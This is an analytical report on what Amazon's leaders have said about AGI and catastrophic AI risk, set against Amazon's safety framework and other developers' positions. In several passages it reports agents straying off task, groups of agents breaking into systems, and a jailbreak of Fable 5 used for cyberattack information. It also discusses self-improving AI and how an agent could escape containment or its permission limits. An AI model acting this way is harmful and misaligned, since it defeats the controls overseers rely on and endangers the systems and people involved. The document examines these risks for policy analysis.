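The March announcement favored Nova Act in other ways. It put the 90% on single actions next to the 30–60% that leading models scored on whole browser tasks, though the two figures aren't comparable. It also claimed "best-in-class performance" on benchmarks including GroundUI Web, but its own table showed Nova Act last of three on that benchmark, with 80.5% against 82.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 82.3% for OpenAI's agent.

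### Luan's claims and the results of 2026

Luan told Heath in August 2025 that a typical browser agent took four times as long as it should and failed one time in three. Agents failed far more often on longer jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the same test.

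This index comes fairly close to testing both men's definitions, since it covers paid computer work and uses professionals as the standard. By that measure, AGI had not arrived by November 2026, as the best agent still fell short on more than half of the projects. But the score had risen more than sixteenfold, and Luan's view that AGI was "not super far away" looks more plausible than it did when he said it. Reliability also remained a problem for Amazon. *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June that AWS was trying to stop agents from straying off task.

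In his Decoder interview, Luan said progress had not slowed, although the episode's introduction promised to explain why he thought it had. He brought up the question himself, noting that people had wondered whether OpenAI's GPT-5 pointed to a slowdown, and said, "100 percent I think the answer is no". He argued that each training method brings fast gains and then levels off, by which time another has taken over, and he expected agents to bring the next burst. The rise in the Remote Labor Index supports his view of the pace of progress, though it can't show how much of the gain came from the kind of practice he recommended.

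He did say that language models were becoming more alike, which he explained with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models trained on enough data about the same world end up representing it in the same way. He thought agents were an exception. The 2026 results are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% on the index, which looks like convergence, but Fable 5.2 scored nearly twice as high.

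Luan's forecast for Amazon itself was less accurate. He told Heath that the lab was less than a year from a "GPT for RL agents" moment, apparently meaning one broadly capable agent trained across a vast number of gyms. He said Amazon would reach the frontier if it worked out the method first. By August 2026 Luan had left and Amazon had closed the San Francisco site, where the team had peaked at about 80 people, GeekWire reported. Amazon kept selling Nova Act. Ergo's large deficit on very long tasks suggests that Luan was right about the importance of agents but that other companies made more progress with them.

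Luan announced his departure on LinkedIn in February 2026, while he was still at Amazon. "With AGI so close," he wrote, he had decided to spend all his time "teaching AI systems brand new capabilities", according to GeekWire. He did not define AGI or say when he expected it. The note also promoted whatever he would do next, which he described only as "a bet". Six months earlier he had dismissed benchmarks as "people studying for the exam", but CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* quotes another line from the note, in which he called it "quite satisfying" to see Nova Act at the top of a benchmark leaderboard.

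### What they said about danger

A search of both men's interviews and statements from their time at Amazon found no remark about weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. They may have discussed these subjects in talks that nobody transcribed.

Prasad came closest in 2023, when he told Albergotti that "we'll have a much better planet if AGI does its things right", but he didn't say what would happen otherwise. He also talked about "aligning" models. Safety researchers use that word for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but Prasad's examples were about stopping Alexa from making things up and getting it to give suitable answers.

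Luan always discussed accidents, such as the deleted database, as reasons customers would abandon a product. When Heath told him it was "terrifying" to think of giving error-prone models access to a bank account or a science lab, Luan replied with his case for trial and error. His reply addressed the worry about mistakes, but not what a reliable agent might do for someone with bad intentions. His own example of a good agent was one that could run a biology laboratory, choosing and carrying out experiments until it found a drug. He did not mention that similar skills might help someone make a weapon.

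Heath also raised the idea of AGI as a model that can improve itself, an ability that many researchers think could lead to people losing control of AI. Luan found the idea scientifically interesting but asked "to what end", and said he didn't "really care, personally" whether an AGI was improving itself. He was explaining why he cared more about usefulness, so the remark doesn't show that he had considered the danger and dismissed it.

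## What Amazon's leaders have said about AI risk, compared with other developers

Amazon's most specific statements about catastrophic risk are in policy documents. Its executives have said much less about it, mostly in the second half of 2026.

### Commitments and the safety framework

In July 2023, Amazon and six other companies made voluntary promises about AI safety at the White House. They agreed to test models before release, including for biological and cyber dangers, and to involve outside experts. That October, Amazon wrote a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The paper's subjects include security, vulnerability reporting, privacy and bias, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

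Amazon signed a more demanding set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company that signed would publish a safety framework and decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable. If it couldn't bring a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, which sets a threshold for each of three dangers. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could teach a non-expert to reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. In both cases, the help must exceed what people can already get from published research or a search engine. A model crosses the third threshold if it could fully replace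 human researchers in building models that pose severe risks.

Amazon tests for these abilities with benchmarks, with experts who try to misuse the model, and with "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon promises not to release it until safeguards are in place. The testers report their results to the senior vice-president in charge of building the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leaders make the final decision. Amazon took advice on the framework from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, but no outsider has a vote on a launch. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD, describes much the same process.

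The framework is narrower than the Seoul promise because Amazon commits not to release a dangerous model but doesn't commit to stop developing one. This difference matters most for automated AI research, where a company could use such a model internally without releasing it.

All three thresholds in Amazon's framework are also about people misusing a model. None covers a model that escapes its developers' control, except so far as automated research might lead to one. The framework has no threshold for autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself and keeps running without human help, although METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) mentions it as one of the dangers that developers' policies have covered.

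Ergo raises a newer difficulty because customers can download it and run it themselves. Several of the safeguards Amazon lists, such as filters on what users type and what the model answers, work only while Amazon is running the model. Amazon also tries to train its models to resist malicious alteration, but Ergo's safety depends much more than Nova's on whether it falls below the thresholds.

Amazon's executives seldom discuss the framework's three dangers. Jassy's shareholder letters never mention them, and no remark about weapons or cyberattacks has turned up from Prasad's or Luan's time at the company. Of the three, Amazon's current leaders appear to have spoken publicly only about cyberattacks, and only in 2026.

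### Jassy's reported warning in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would disable both models worldwide. According to an unnamed source in a Reuters report, Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with senior officials that week (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026).

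Amazon did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic replied in a blog post about the order rather than about Jassy, writing that the government believed there was a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguard that stops people using Fable 5 to look for flaws in software.

Other outlets gave more detail. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, wrote that Jassy told officials that researchers had used Fable 5 to get information for cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal account, adds that the researchers worked for Amazon and that Jassy spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Constantin's headline says Jassy reportedly triggered the crackdown and Tech Times' says Amazon did, but the Reuters source said only that Jassy was one of several people who raised concerns. The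 timing makes a connection between his concerns and the crackdown likely, but officials may have acted on other warnings too.

If these accounts are right, Jassy acted against Amazon's immediate financial interest. Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and AWS sold Anthropic's models. A less flattering explanation is that Amazon would have shared the blame for a serious attack because it sold those models. Either way, he apparently took one of the framework's dangers seriously enough to raise it with the government, but he did so in private, and the public learned of it from an anonymous source.

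### The September statement on slowing down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling on the industry to slow AI development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him, according to the Chinese news report *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026). The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia said companies should assess and control the risks themselves, and President Trump called the worries a hoax.

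Amazon took no public position until 17 September, when a spokesperson told Reuters, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety" (*Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). The spokesperson added that developers should release models when they are ready and safe to use, which requires rigorous testing and strong safeguards.

Amazon did not call for a slowdown, but it doesn't seem to have argued against one either. The Spanish version, Reuters' *Amazon se suma al debate sobre seguridad de IA, pide pruebas rigurosas* (2026), slightly overstates Amazon's position in its summary, which describes the company as distancing itself from the proposal.

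The statement's sentence "There are risks if that doesn't happen collectively" is ambiguous, but the spokesperson more likely meant that it is dangerous if only some companies test their models properly. In the fuller text given by IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, the sentence comes straight after the one about testing and safeguards. A photo caption in the English report instead explains "that" as progress in developing AI, which would make the sentence a warning against falling behind. The likelier reading is close to one of the usual arguments for common rules, and the spokesperson went on to say that the industry would work with governments on suitable protections.

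The rest of the statement commits Amazon to very little, because nobody in the debate was proposing to release unsafe models. Amazon did not answer the two questions in dispute: who should decide whether a model is safe, and whether developers should keep building stronger models while the methods for checking them are still poor.

Jassy spoke at Harvard Business School that same day. Pazzanese (2026), in *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO*, reports his remarks on competition between models, the cost of running them and the future of work. The article mentions "safety" once, as something customers want from a model along with intelligence, cost and access control. It is a short account, not a transcript, so he may have said more.

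### Jassy on cybersecurity in October

Jassy came closer to giving a view on catastrophic risk on *The a16z Show*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, on 23 October. According to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), he argued that people should not focus only on the more outlandish scenarios, such as AI destroying humanity, but should also pay attention to the most urgent threat, cybersecurity. Models can now find large numbers of software flaws that people had missed. He said a company will be unable to defend itself unless agents can repair its code and deploy the repairs within minutes. The source paraphrases him in Chinese, so "outlandish" may be stronger or weaker than the word he used.

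Jassy was setting priorities and did not say that AI could never destroy humanity. His priority fits the warning he reportedly gave in June. But the two dangers are more closely related than his contrast implies, because an AI that can find flaws nobody else has noticed is useful to criminals and would also be better at escaping its developers' containment. His remedy was more AI, which Amazon sells, but that alone doesn't make it a bad remedy, since human programmers can't fix thousands of flaws in minutes.

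In the same interview, according to 叶's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, he said that if the United States failed to build data centres, countries such as China would take the lead and set the norms. He was answering criticism of data centres' use of water and power, not Amodei's proposal. Still, anyone with that concern about China has a reason to be wary of a slowdown, at least one that China did not join.

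### Garman's "emergency brake" in November

On 23 November 2026, Garman published a 1,300-word blog post on AI safety, the longest statement on the subject by any Amazon executive that year. *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the post appeared amid fears about rogue agents, after accounts of groups of agents working together to break into computer systems.

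Garman compared AI to a car, whose driver relies on the ordinary brakes and steering and keeps the emergency brake "as a last resort". He argued that companies should similarly build AI systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". He said an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Developers should stress-test these controls, because AI sometimes behaves unexpectedly, and monitor their models continuously. He also warned that "hype" about safety could distract leaders from this work, and he apparently counted halting the production of new models as a distraction.

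This is good advice for a company using agents in its own business. If an agent has no permission to delete customer records, it doesn't matter much whether it tries to delete them because of a mistake, a hacker's instructions or a goal of its own. The company doesn't need to know what the model is actually trying to do, which researchers still can't reliably determine.

The approach is weaker against the dangers in Amazon's own framework. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't restrict the agent that is helping. Software also enforces the permissions, and Jassy had said a month earlier that models were finding software flaws that people had missed, so an agent with that ability might get around its limits. Garman's call for stress tests is a partial answer, but the tests would have to keep up with rapidly improving models.

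The car comparison is also a weaker argument against a slowdown than against a kill switch. A kill switch is like an emergency brake, which stops one car when something has gone wrong. Amodei's proposal is more like a speed limit, which applies to every driver before anything has happened, and speed limits are useful even when every car is well engineered.

Moore (2026), in *'Get the foundation right'*, read the post as an attempt to play down fears about AI. The post was also well timed for AWS, since eight days later Garman used re:Invent to present Greenlight, a service that keeps agents within limits their owners set (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*). Garman may be right about permissions, but he was recommending something that AWS was about to sell. The headline of Wheatley (2026), *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes the commercial purpose well, because customers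 who trust the limits will let agents do more.

### Bezos

Bezos has been more direct than either man, though not recently. In December 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even AI well short of general intelligence could be used to make extremely destructive weapons. But he thought powerful AI was much more likely to help or even save humanity than to destroy it. This seems to be the closest any of Amazon's leaders has come to calling AI a possible catastrophe. In 2026 he drew more notice for an economic forecast. The Business Times' *AI will lead to labour shortages, Amazon founder Bezos says* (2026) reports his argument that people have "endless" things to do and that AI will remove the barriers holding them back.

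### Comparison with other developers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it.

| Company | Did a top executive sign the 2023 statement? | Had it published a frontier safety policy by December 2025? | Did its leaders back a slowdown in September 2026? |
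|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes, Amodei proposed it |
| OpenAI | Yes, Sam Altman | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, technology chief Kevin Scott | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |

Leaders at four of the six companies have publicly treated AI as a possible catastrophe by signing the statement. At Amazon, Bezos partly did so in his remark about weapons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, openly ridiculed the idea of AI taking over the world.

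Shareholder letters are not much use for this comparison. Jassy's letters never mention catastrophic risk, but Anthropic became a listed company only in November 2026, and Google DeepMind, as a division of Alphabet, has no outside shareholders to write to.

Amazon has a written frontier safety policy, as its competitors do. METR counted 12 companies with such policies, including all six in the table. Amazon differs from most of them in what its leaders are willing to say personally, where its record is close to Meta's. This difference may matter less than it appears to, because the executives who signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 committed themselves to little by signing and went on building stronger models.

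### Why Amazon's leaders say less

No Amazon executive seems to have explained this, so the following explanations are inferences from the company's interests and its leaders' other remarks.

Amazon's models trail the best ones, as DeSantis has admitted. In July 2026 Amazon was cutting back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier effort, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), which cites Business Insider. A company without the most capable models faces fewer questions about what its models might do, which probably explains some of Amazon's silence before 2026. It doesn't explain why Amazon held back from supporting a slowdown, since a developer that is behind could use the time to catch up.

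Amazon sells computing power, and developers who slowed down might buy less of it. Jassy is spending heavily to meet demand, so he has an obvious reason not to encourage a slowdown. But a slowdown might cost Amazon little at first. Jassy told Andreessen Horowitz that AWS's capacity was sold out for 2026, nearly sold out for 2027 and largely taken for 2028.

Amazon may also have kept quiet because it owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. But the heads of both companies supported a slowdown, so Amazon could have done the same without contradicting either. If the reports from June are accurate, Jassy was also prepared to cause Anthropic serious trouble over a security flaw.

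Microsoft doesn't fit either of these financial explanations well. Like Amazon, it rents out computing power on a huge scale, and it owns a large stake in OpenAI, but its leadership still backed Amodei. Amazon's interests may make its leaders more comfortable staying silent, but they clearly don't force them to.

The remaining possibility is that Amazon's leaders think the gravest risks are small or remote. Their own remarks support this explanation more than the others, particularly Jassy's ranking of the dangers in October, Garman's complaint about hype and Bezos's optimism in 2023. The interviewer in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* thought Garman might be the most "full-throated optimist" in the series, although they were discussing jobs. This view of the risks is the most likely main explanation for 2026, but the evidence is a handful of remarks, one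 of them available only in paraphrase.

### Whether Amazon should say more

There is a reasonable case for Amazon's restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI train the most capable models and know more about what those models can do, so a warning from Jassy might add little. Critics often accuse AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous, and Amazon has mostly avoided that. In computer security, a researcher who finds a serious flaw usually tells the people who can fix it before telling the public, because an early announcement helps attackers. By that standard, taking a jailbreak to officials was more responsible than writing an essay about it.

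The opposing argument is that Amazon has too much influence over AI to leave the subject to others. It supplies computing power to two of the leading developers and chooses which models to offer on Bedrock. It is also asking communities to accept new data centres when, Bensinger writes, American voters have rejected their rapid construction. People asked to live beside these data centres can fairly expect Amazon to say what it thinks AI might do.

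The June episode strengthens that argument. Security practice justifies keeping the details of a jailbreak private, but it doesn't justify withholding a general view of how dangerous frontier models are, or of what Amazon would do if a customer's model crossed one of Amazon's own thresholds. The framework covers only models that Amazon develops, and most of the frontier models running on its computers belong to other companies.
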